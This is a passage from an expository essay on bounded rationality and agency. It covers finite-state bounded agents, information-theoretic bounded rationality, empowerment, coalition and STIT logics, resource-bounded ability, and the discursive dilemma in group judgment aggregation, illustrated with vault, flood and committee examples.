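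The definition does not count the time it takes to find the program. This omission is reasonable for a mail sorter, whose designers can work for months on a machine that will then handle millions of letters. The definition fits less well for agents that have to revise their procedures while using them, as people and governments do.

### Counting internal states

A machine can also be too small, however fast it is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from the fact that no computer can store an endless history. It has to keep a finite summary, which they call the agent's state. Their bounded agent has four parts: a finite set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, a policy $\pi$ that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an update rule $u$. At each step after the start,

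$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's last action and $o_t$ is its latest observation. The state includes everything inside the agent, including what it has learned and how it learns. The agent's size is the number of states in $S$.

An agent that has to press a button on exactly every fifth tick of a clock, while everything it observes stays the same, needs five internal states. With five, it can count from 0 to 4 and start again. With only four, it would be in the same state twice within any five consecutive ticks, and because its observations never change, it would then repeat a cycle of four ticks or fewer. No such cycle produces a press on exactly every fifth tick. An agent with a single state could press at random with a probability of one in five, which would give the right average, but only about 8% of the gaps between presses would be exactly five ticks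 long.

If a bell rang on every fifth tick, the agent would need only two states, one for having just heard the bell and one for not. The memory an agent needs therefore depends on what its surroundings record. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies observations that guarantee something about the past, such as a folded page corner that shows where a reader stopped. It proves that an agent can drop at least one observation from a history containing such an "artifact" and predict its next observation just as well.

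Martin and colleagues trained simulated agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A simple learner that had 16 adjustable weights per action and could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than a learner with 64 weights and no marked path. But the shortest path also shows the way to the goal, so this guidance may explain some of the gain. When the researchers marked other paths instead, some reduced the memory the agents needed and others did not.

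Abel and colleagues introduced their definition to say when a learning agent has converged, or settled down, and they propose two tests. An agent's behaviour has converged when the number of states needed to reproduce its future behaviour stops falling. For example, a gambler who tries several slot machines and then plays one for ever ends up needing only one state. An agent's performance has converged when the largest difference in how it can fare on separate visits to the same internal state stops shrinking. If that difference reaches zero, the agent's prospects are the same every time it returns to a given state.

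An agent's behaviour and its results can settle at different times. A program that always sends lorries over the same bridge has settled behaviour from the first day, but its results will change when the bridge closes. Settled behaviour may even be a bad sign. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) constructs a setting in which the agent is part of its environment, so it always has less capacity than the environment. In that setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

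The number of states an agent has does not measure its speed. The update rule can be any function, so an agent with enough states could store perfect chess play, but no one could tell from the number of states whether it could find the right move before its time ran out.

### Paying to depart from a default

The fourth approach starts from habit. An agent has a default policy, which costs nothing to follow, and thinking is whatever moves it away from that default. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that chooses its probabilities of action, $P(x)$, to maximise

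$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P$ has moved from the default $Q$. The resource parameter $\alpha$ sets the price of moving: when $\alpha$ is large, information is cheap. The solution is

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} Q(x')\,e^{\alpha U(x')}},$$

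so the agent starts with its default and shifts probability towards better actions, by an amount that depends on $\alpha$.

An agent chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If by default it picks each equally often, it chooses the better action with probability $e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha}+1)$. The last column below shows the result for an agent that by default picks the better action only one time in ten.

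| Resource parameter $\alpha$ | Probability of better action, even default | Information used, even default | Probability of better action, bad habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 bits | 0.69 |

With the even default, choosing correctly every time would take one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first 0.16 bits raise the probability of a correct choice by 0.23, and the next 0.56 bits raise it by only 0.22. The habit matters as much as the resources, since at $\alpha = 1$ the agent with the bad habit still usually chooses the worse action.

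The logarithm comes from a model of thinking as search. An agent that draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one needs, on average, 10 draws if a tenth of the options are acceptable and 100 if a hundredth are. Ortega and colleagues want the effort of narrowing the options in successive steps to add up. The probabilities of those steps multiply, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

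An agent can follow the resulting policy without calculating it. In the example with the even default, it tosses a coin to pick a candidate. It always accepts the better action, and accepts the worse one with probability $e^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.37 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.05 at $\alpha = 3$. If it rejects the candidate, it tosses again. This procedure is similar to Simon's satisficing, but randomised. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, so a longer list requires more draws only if good options become rarer.

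Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent faces an endless regress if it subtracts the cost of thinking from the value of each option and maximises the difference. The difference is just another utility function, and maximising it has its own costs, which the agent would also have to subtract. Russell and Subramanian met a similar problem with metalevel rationality and solved it by having a designer do the optimising. Ortega and colleagues instead suppose that the agent pursues its original aim until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. An observer can then describe the choice as a trade-off between utility and cost, although the agent never made that trade-off.

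One number probably cannot represent every kind of limit. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends measuring limits by the amount of information processed, arguing that using more of any resource must go with processing more information. But an earlier statement of the theory, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), left for future work how this measure relates to the time and memory that a computer needs. In chess, for example, a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so selecting one takes less than five bits, whether the position is trivial or would occupy a grandmaster for an hour. When they illustrate how an agent searches its options, Ortega and colleagues assume that it can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps, but in chess most of the computation goes into evaluating the moves.

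### Which treatments depend on an ideal

Millgram argues that older research on bounded rationality tries to approximate a correct calculation that often doesn't exist, because few people's preferences yield a utility function. The agent's options may also not form a definite set if the considerations that could overturn a decision are endless.

This objection applies most directly to the information-theoretic approach, where a perfect maximiser is an agent with unlimited $\alpha$. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which applies such a model to consumer demand, places every real agent between that maximiser and pure habit. Ortega and colleagues partly answer the objection by deriving utilities from an agent's tendencies to choose. The agent doesn't need to store a complete ranking, but its tendencies must be stable enough to yield one.

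Bounded optimality doesn't assume a perfect reasoner, but it still defines a best program, which requires a utility function and a probability for each environment. This causes little trouble for a mail sorter, because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and the designers can supply it. It causes more trouble for Millgram's friend with her protected free day, or for a government whose ministries disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Millgram's argument therefore applies to bounded optimality too, but mainly when the agents weren't designed for a single task.

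Abel and colleagues define a bounded agent by its parts, and their tests of convergence compare the agent with itself at other times. They refer to an optimum only when they state the learning problem, which is to find the best-performing agent in a given set. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead defines a bounded agent by how far its success rate may fall short of an optimal agent's, on goals up to a certain complexity. This definition applies only where an optimal agent exists.

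Bratman and colleagues only require an agent to judge whether reconsidering a plan on a given occasion would be worth the time. An agent can often do this without being able to rank every possible course of action. They describe an ideal override only to say that nobody could build it. The philosopher John Pollock went further in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, arguing that expected values do not allow a straightforward comparison of plans and that a realistic agent cannot aim to find optimal ones. The planning architecture therefore largely escapes the objection to ideals, but it is still open to Millgram's other point, that planning breaks down in places such as failed states.

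### Deciding well without being able to act

All four treatments concern how an agent chooses among a given set of actions. Suppose the government in the flood can only announce the evacuation on the radio. A plan then has no rival options to filter out. Any program that makes the announcement at once is bounded-optimal, and it needs only one internal state. The default policy is also the best policy, so no computation is needed to get from one to the other. The government's decision is perfect by all four measures, but it still cannot move anyone out of the valley.

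*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists four limits on any AI agent in use: the actions available to it, its interfaces with other systems, its permissions and its computing power. A faster processor eases only the limit on computing power. An agent may also lack permission to do something it is able to do, such as delete a database.

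## Limits on what an agent can bring about

The government that could only announce an evacuation on the radio had a small option set, meaning that few courses of action were open to it. An option set is better measured by the differences an agent's actions can make than by the number of actions. With forty transmitters, the government would have forty ways to make the announcement and still no way to move anyone. Information theorists express those differences in bits, while logicians list the outcomes that an agent or a group can guarantee.

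A vault with two keys shows how the two approaches differ. Ana and Ben each hold one key, and the vault opens only if they turn both at the same moment, so they can open it together but not alone.

### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own later observations. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information it could send:

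$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Here $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is how much someone would learn about $A$, on average, from seeing $S$. The maximum is over every possible $p(a)$, so it doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

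The formula becomes simple when each action has exactly one result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that mutual information is the uncertainty about the result $S$ minus the uncertainty that remains once the action $A$ is known. Here no uncertainty remains, so empowerment is the greatest possible uncertainty about $S$. Uncertainty is greatest when all $n$ distinguishable results are equally likely, which gives $\log_2 n$ bits.

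Suppose a lorry driver stands at a junction where eight roads lead to eight recognisably different places. The driver's empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a barrier leaves only two places within reach, empowerment falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and if it leaves only one, empowerment is zero. A second road to a place the driver can already reach does not increase empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. There are 3,125 sequences of five such moves, but they reach only about 11 squares from the most confined position and about 46 from the most open, so empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

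Uncertainty about what other agents will do lowers an agent's empowerment. If Ana sees only whether the vault opens, her empowerment depends on how often Ben turns his key.

| How often Ben turns his key | Ana's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits |
| Half the time | 0.32 bits |
| 99 times in 100 | 0.96 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

Treated as a single agent, Ana and Ben have four combinations of moves but only two results, open and shut, so together they have 1 bit. If they can also see the positions of both keys, they can tell all four combinations apart and the figure rises to 2 bits, although the vault works as before.

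Empowerment therefore depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can change. In one simulation that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent that can push a box but not sense it has no more empowerment near the box than far away. If it can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher nearby. This makes sense for an animal learning what it can control, but it is a drawback when measuring what a government can bring about. A broadcast might persuade thousands of people to leave the valley and still add nothing to the government's empowerment if the government had no way of finding out. An analyst can avoid this by choosing a suitable $S$, such as where the residents are, whether or not the government can see them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes such a choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent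 wants to control.

The analyst also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Over one step, an agent locked in a room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, if no wall is right beside it. Over a hundred steps, an agent in the maze can reach any of the 100 squares from any starting point, so dead ends and crossroads all have the same empowerment, $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

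### What a group can ensure

If Ana can act to bring about one state of the world and Ben another, those two facts do not determine what happens when both act at once. Pauly (2002) starts from this problem with describing agents one at a time in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*. The paper's coalition logic therefore attaches a game to every state, in which each agent picks an action and the combination fixes the next state.

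A coalition $C$, which may be one agent or several, can ensure an outcome $\varphi$ if it has a joint action that leads to $\varphi$ whatever everyone else does. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*,

$$s \models \langle C \rangle \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \exists\,\sigma_C\ \forall\,\sigma_{\overline{C}}:\ o(s, \sigma_C, \sigma_{\overline{C}}) \models \varphi,$$

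where $s$ is the present state, $\sigma_C$ is the coalition's joint action, $\sigma_{\overline{C}}$ is what everyone else does, and $o$ gives the resulting state. Ana cannot ensure that the vault opens, because Ben might leave his key alone, and Ben is in the same position. Together they can ensure it. Each of them can also ensure that it stays shut, so each has a veto.

The option set can also list outcomes without the actions that produce them. *Beyond Ability* (2026) describes an "effectivity function", which lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can enforce. Ana and Ben can each enforce {shut} alone, and together they can enforce either {open} or {shut}.

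Wang works out what follows when a coalition cannot ensure an outcome. No part of the coalition can ensure it either, but two agents who each can't do something may be able to do it together, as the vault example shows. An agent that can do either of two things may also be unable to do both. A crew with one pump can save the hospital or the waterworks, but not both. Two crews could save both if one can save the hospital and the other can save the waterworks.

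An agent may be unable to ensure an outcome even when no one else can prevent it. Suppose a vault opens only when Ana and Ben, choosing secretly and simultaneously, set their dials to the same one of two positions. Ben can't prevent the vault from opening even though Ana can't ensure that it opens, because whichever position he picks might match hers.

If all the agents together cannot ensure an outcome, no combination of their actions leads to it. This helps diagnose the failed evacuation. If there are enough buses in the valley, the government, the bus company and the drivers can jointly empty it, and the difficulty is getting them to act together. If there are no buses, a better chain of command will not help.

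The phrase "whatever everyone else does" sets a very high standard. Even if Ben turns his key 99 times in 100, Ana can't ensure that the vault opens, although her empowerment is 0.96 bits. By the same standard, a government can ensure hardly anything that depends on its citizens, since they could all refuse. Coalition logic suits security guarantees, where one unlikely move by an opponent matters. Empowerment better describes ordinary influence, provided the analyst knows how others are likely to behave.

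### Seeing to it that something happens

Coalition logic describes what agents could do, while a related family of logics, called STIT after "sees to it that", describes what they actually do. *The Logic of Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) pictures time as a tree whose branches are possible futures, or "histories". An agent usually can't select a single history, but it can rule some out by acting. At each moment, its possible choices divide the histories into groups called choice cells. The agent sees to it that $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds in every history in the cell it has chosen.

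Four histories pass through the moment when Ana and Ben reach for their keys: both turn, only Ana turns, only Ben turns, or neither does. If Ana turns her key, her choice cell contains the first two histories, and the vault opens only in the one where Ben also turns his. So even when the vault opens, Ana has not seen to it that it opens, and neither has Ben. The pair has, because their joint choice leaves only the history in which both turn. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, call joint agency strict when every participant is essential. If a bystander were added to the pair, the larger group would still see to it that the vault opens, but not strictly.

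On this basic definition, everyone always sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history. The "deliberative" version of STIT therefore adds a negative condition that $\varphi$ must be false in some history through the same moment, which excludes outcomes that were inevitable at that moment.

As a result, one agent cannot, in the technical sense, see to it that another agent sees to something, as Belnap and Perloff show. Suppose Ben sees to it that the vault stays shut by leaving his key alone. He must then also have the choice of turning it, and if he and Ana choose independently, nothing she does at that moment can remove that choice. In everyday speech, we can still say that a commander "saw to it that the engineers built the levee", so Belnap and Perloff look for other ways to describe such cases, including forced choices and the creation of obligations. For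 example, a commander can see to it that the engineers have a duty to build the levee, though they still choose whether to build it.

### Adding a budget

Ana and Ben may be willing to turn their keys and still lack the means. Logics of ability under resource bounds add a budget, $b$. In *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018), a coalition $A$ can bring about a set of states $\rho$ in one step if it has a joint action $\sigma_A$ with

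$$cons(s, \sigma_A) \le b \quad\text{and}\quad out(s, \sigma_A) \subseteq \rho.$$

The coalition must have enough resources for the action, and every possible result of the action must lie in the target set. Suppose the locks are electric and each turn uses one unit of charge. With two units, one for each key, the pair can open the vault. If they have only one unit, their keys and possible movements are the same, but they can't open it because the only joint action that works uses two.

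The logic lists the resources each agent needs separately, so it also matters who holds them. If Ana has two units of charge and Ben has none, they have enough in total but cannot open the vault unless the model lets Ana pass a unit to Ben. Many organisations have the same difficulty when one department has money left over and another can't pay for its part of the job.

Budgets become harder to analyse when agents can produce resources as well as use them. In *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015) study a logic that covers sequences of actions and sets no limit on how much agents may produce or consume. They prove that a computer can always determine whether a coalition has a given ability, but that the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. A group may therefore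 have an ability but lack the computer memory to find out. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* makes the calculation finite by including one resource that limits the length of any course of action, as the hours before a flood limit how many trips a lorry can make.

### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

All these models assume that an agent could choose any of the actions on its list. If Ana is a robot running a deterministic program, her exact physical state already determines whether she will turn her key, so she may seem to have only one option.

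List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different arrangements of a robot's circuits can fit the same description of its beliefs, goals and situation, and they need not all lead to the same action.

| Physical state now | Ana now, as an agent | Physical state next | Ana next, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Holding the key, about to choose | $y_1$ | Turns the key |
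| $x_2$ | Holding the key, about to choose | $y_2$ | Leaves the key alone |

Each physical state leads to exactly one other, but the description "holding the key, about to choose" fits both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it is compatible with either action. List calls an action agentially possible if it is compatible with the agent's state as described at the level of agency. He adds that explanations in terms of choice require such alternatives. For example, political scientists who explain a vote by the voter's preferences assume that the voter could have picked another party.

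The main objection is that the robot is always in either $x_1$ or $x_2$. If it is in $x_1$, it will turn the key, and it seems to have another option only because the looser description leaves something out. List answers that neither level's account of what is possible is the only valid one, and that a system can be deterministic in its details and still indeterministic in the best account of its large-scale behaviour.

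List's notion works well for describing limits because it distinguishes being unable to do something from not doing it. A robot without a key differs from one that holds a key and leaves it alone, because no physical state that fits the description "has no key" leads to a turned key. His account is less persuasive as an answer to people, such as the philosopher Helen Steward, who think that real alternatives must remain open given every physical fact. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes her view that agency itself is incompatible with determinism, even in very simple animals.

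Describing a system loosely also makes it easy to find alternatives. A die about to land is compatible with six results if nobody specifies its exact motion, yet it has no options. List therefore attributes choice only where doing so gives a clearly better explanation than a purely mechanical account. He denies it to a thermostat and to a simple chess computer, because a rule that maps each position to the next explains the chess computer equally well. But he would allow it for an AI system so complex that mechanical explanation is practically infeasible. This test is awkward for a realist like List because what is feasible depends partly on who is explaining, and better tools for tracing a program's workings should not take away its alternatives.

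In a deterministic world, a program that always sends lorries down the same road transmits no information through its actions, because nobody could learn anything from seeing where the lorries went. Empowerment avoids this problem because it is calculated from the roads the lorries could have taken, regardless of which one the program picks. If they could have taken any of eight roads, the program's empowerment is still 3 bits. Whether the other seven roads are options for the program, or only for its lorries, depends on what counts as the agent.

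### Influencing and being influenced

An agent that can change its surroundings may also respond to them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They measure influence in both directions with directed information, which for two sequences $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};\, Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1}).$$

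Each term measures how much information the $X$s so far give about the next $Y$, beyond what the earlier $Y$s already give. If the $X$s are actions and the $Y$s are observations, the sum measures how much the agent influences what it observes. Swapping the two and adjusting the timing gives a measure of how much the observations influence the agent.

An agent's actions are its environment's inputs, and its observations are the environment's outputs, so the plasticity of one equals the empowerment of the other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two people playing poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which increases both her empowerment and how much her play can influence Bob.

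An agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period provably cannot add up to more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. One example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn a lot from the light (plasticity) but not control it (empowerment). In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the more the mouse can control the light, the less it can learn from it. This trade-off applies to the influence an agent actually exerts, not to all the influence its body would allow, and an agent can still alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

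As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, the definition oddly gives every agent zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment. A driver who steers round every bend of a fixed course would count as uninfluenced by the road, because the road could not have been different. They suggest measuring the environment's effect on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since a driver who has forgotten the course can still be surprised by it.

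Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This condition cannot be sufficient, because their own result shows that whenever an agent meets it, the agent's environment does too, and so would also be an agent. A definition of agency must also include goals, as List's does.

### Knowing how, and caring which

Suppose the vault has a keypad with 10,000 possible codes instead of two keys. In basic coalition logic, a thief who doesn't know the code can still ensure that the vault opens, because one of the thief's possible actions is to enter the right code. Most people would say that the thief can't open it. Singh, who studies the logic of know-how, similarly argues that an agent can carry out a plan that depends on some condition only if it knows whether the condition holds. Logicians, including Herzig, Lorini and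 Troquard in *Action Theories* (2018), have extended theories of action to include knowledge, but Wang leaves inability under imperfect information for later work.

Empowerment reflects this kind of ignorance if the analyst calculates it from the agent's own information. To a thief who knows nothing about the code, every entry has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of working. Whether the vault opens then gives no information about which code the thief entered, so the thief's empowerment is zero. For someone who knows the code, it is 1 bit. The AI system in the flood had the information it needed but not the time. Abel and colleagues suggest representing limits on computation and memory by taking the maximum only over the policies an agent could actually run. One formula then covers both kinds of limit, but the analyst still has to work out which policies the agent could run.

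Members of a group also need to know what the others will choose. Ana and Ben can together ensure that the vault with two dials opens by picking the same position. If they can't communicate and each picks at random, they will fail half the time. In coalition logic they still count as able to open it, because the logic assumes that members can coordinate.

Empowerment also leaves out the value of outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that no variable in the formula represents a goal. A driver who can choose between eight flooded dead ends has 3 bits of empowerment, while one whose only road leads to dry ground has none. Klyubin and colleagues partly defend the measure by arguing that options are often a proxy for what an organism needs, since more sugar around a bacterium or more money in a bank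 account makes more things possible. Seeking more options is sensible when nobody knows what an agent will need next, but it can mislead when the aim is clear. Salge and colleagues warn that a system that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. Coalition logic does better here because whoever uses it has to name the outcome, though it doesn't measure how much the outcome is worth.

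### Where the agent ends

Each of these measures starts with a boundary between the agent and everything else. Abel and colleagues argue that this boundary is a choice, and they cite the computer scientist Nan Jiang's result that moving it can even change which policy is best for the agent. In a learning program, for example, the agent might be the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

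Even after someone has drawn the boundary between a system and its surroundings, whether the system counts as an agent depends on further choices. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own action, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, but a formal test for this gives different answers depending on which causal variables the model includes. Similarly, a system that follows a fixed rule, giving each input its own response, is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

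Claims about ability are still factual once someone has specified the agents, actions and outcomes. For example, Ana cannot open the two-key vault alone, but she and Ben can open it together. Coalition logic helps here because every statement of ability must specify a coalition. The choice of boundary matters most when it is unclear whom that coalition's name covers. A bank that employs both key holders can open its own vault if they count as parts of the bank. If they count as separate agents whom the bank has to persuade, it can't ensure that the vault opens, even if it owns both keys.

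## How a group can be an agent, and what limits its decisions

Whether the bank can open its own vault depends on what turns its staff into one agent. Philosophers who think a group can be an agent usually point to how it makes decisions. Group decision-making also has a limit that individuals don't face, because a group can reach contradictory conclusions by voting even when each member's views are consistent.

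### How many decisions become one

The philosopher Peter French gave the classic account of how a corporation can act in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart, which fixes the posts and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's. These rules include procedures, such as a vote at a proper board meeting, and basic corporate policies. When people in those posts follow the procedures and their decision fits the policies, the structure combines their separate acts into an act of the corporation, done for the corporation's reasons.

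Suppose three directors of the pump manufacturer vote to send all forty pumps to the hospital. One wants a medal, another has a mother on the ward, and the third owes the chair a favour. If they voted at a proper meeting and company policy is to supply emergency services first, French can say that the firm sent the pumps because of that policy, not because of the directors' personal motives. If the three had instead agreed to this in a pub and driven the pumps over themselves, the firm would not have sent them.

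This separates corporate acts from private ones, but it doesn't ensure that a company's decisions are consistent from one meeting to the next, as the decisions of an agent with beliefs and goals mostly should be. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit take up that problem in *Group agency* (2011). They argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people who compose them. On their account, a group must, like any other agent, have beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on both. They don't define group agency by how people act together because, as List explains in *Group Responsibility* (2019), such a definition would leave open what groups have in common with other agents.

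The conditions exclude much of what people do together. Two friends carrying a sofa share an intention, and fishermen who agree to limit their catch are cooperating, but *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) treats the individuals as the agents in both cases. According to a survey also called *Group Agency*, List and Pettit allow that a group agent can form without a shared intention in some circumstances, although most scholars think a group agent requires a group intention.

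That allowance helps with a puzzle in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013). Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it seems that only an existing agent could undertake anything. The puzzle is much less serious if separate individuals can adopt a procedure, each for their own reasons, and the group agent exists once the procedure is working.

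### How consistent members produce an inconsistent group

In the flooded town, an emergency committee has to judge whether the levee will fail ($p$) and whether the road out will stay open ($q$). Its three members, Dora, Emil and Farid, agree to evacuate by road if and only if both are true.

| | $p$: levee will fail | $q$: road will stay open | $p$ and $q$ | not ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
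| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emil | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Farid | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every member is consistent, but the majority accepts $p$, accepts $q$, and rejects "$p$ and $q$". This happens because Dora and Emil accept $p$, Dora and Farid accept $q$, and only Dora accepts both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

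With three premises, a majority can accept each one even though no one accepts all three. List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Two of the three employees therefore accept each premise, but none of them supports giving up the pay rise.

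The questions may come up at different meetings. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it decides each question without regard to its earlier votes, it can end up with an inconsistent programme. To avoid this, it must sometimes follow its earlier votes against the wishes of its present majority, or go back and revise them. A group can therefore fail to stick to its plans even if none of its members has changed their mind.

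A rough calculation, which is not List and Pettit's, shows how common the problem could be. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of accepting $p$ and a 60% chance of accepting $q$. A committee of three then contradicts itself about 12% of the time, and a committee of 101 does so about 96% of the time. In the larger committee, a majority almost always accepts each premise, but only about 36% of members accept both. If each member had an 80% chance of accepting each premise, about 64% would accept both, and a large committee would rarely contradict itself. Real members influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that consulting more people doesn't necessarily help.

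### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some other voting rule could avoid the problem. They considered every rule that takes the members' yes-or-no judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group, and they set three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule has to work for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap views, so nobody's judgment has special weight.
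- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

They also required the group's judgments to be rational. For each proposition before it, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept any proposition before it that follows from those it has already accepted (deductive closure). List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy all these requirements if a group of two or more has to judge $p$, $q$, "$p$ and $q$", and the negation of "$p$ and $q$".

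The table above is enough to prove this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. The propositions $p$, $q$ and "not ($p$ and $q$)" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure makes it accept "$p$ and $q$", which contradicts "not ($p$ and $q$)". If it rejects them, completeness makes it accept "$p$ and $q$", which implies $p$, a proposition it has rejected. Adding pairs of members whose votes cancel out extends the proof to any larger odd number. An even number of members can split equally over "$p$ and $q$", so the rule must accept both it and its negation, or neither.

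Groups can have the same trouble with their goals. Suppose one director prefers the hospital, then the waterworks, then the fire station. A second prefers the waterworks, then the fire station, then the hospital, and a third prefers the fire station, then the hospital, then the waterworks. Majorities prefer the hospital to the waterworks, the waterworks to the fire station, and the fire station to the hospital. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a general theorem about them. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) shows that Condorcet's cycle is a special case of inconsistent majority judgments.

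### What each way out costs

The emergency committee could vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. It would then accept $p$ and $q$ and evacuate the town, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. This premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the members' views on the conclusion no longer count. It also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises, and logic alone doesn't settle that. A member whose firmest belief is that evacuation would be a mistake may reason backwards from it and conclude that one of the premises is false.

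The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. If Farid is determined to stop the evacuation, he can claim to believe that the road will flood. A majority then rejects $q$, and the town doesn't evacuate. List reports the general result that members can't gain by misstating their views if and only if the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments about that proposition and extra support never counts against it. A premise-based procedure fails the first condition.

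If the committee votes only on evacuation, it follows the majority and stays. It then has no collective view of the levee or the road to offer as a reason, and a poll of its members on those questions would support leaving.

Another method is to compromise by choosing the consistent set of judgments that disagrees least with the members' views. On $p$, $q$ and "$p$ and $q$", adopting the views of Dora, Emil or Farid would produce four disagreements in each case, while rejecting all three propositions would produce five. The committee would still need a way to break the three-way tie.

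Delegating to one member gives up anonymity. If Dora decides everything, the committee is as consistent as she is. Delegating to a small panel would not be enough if the other requirements stayed in place, because Pauly, who developed coalition logic, and Martin van Hees proved that only rule by one person can then satisfy them. Companies usually delegate less completely, giving directors the authority to keep the company's positions consistent while leaving shareholders able to revolt. Full delegation also weakens the case for calling the committee an agent in its own right, since its beliefs would be Dora's.

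The group can instead give up completeness by leaving some questions open. If a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes, the committee can't contradict itself in this example, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, who would have to hold the contradictory views personally. But in a committee of three, more than two-thirds means everyone, and the members don't all agree on any proposition in the table. The committee would therefore have no view about the levee, the road or the evacuation. List thinks this approach may suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, though it risks stalemate.

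Majority voting can work when the members can line up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. If their number is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group is as consistent as that person. Dora, Emil and Farid can't form such a line. Discussion might change that, but no group can guarantee that it will, so relying on discussion means giving up universal domain. The last two possibilities are for the group to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what follows from its judgments, but List and Pettit doubt that such judgments could guide action.

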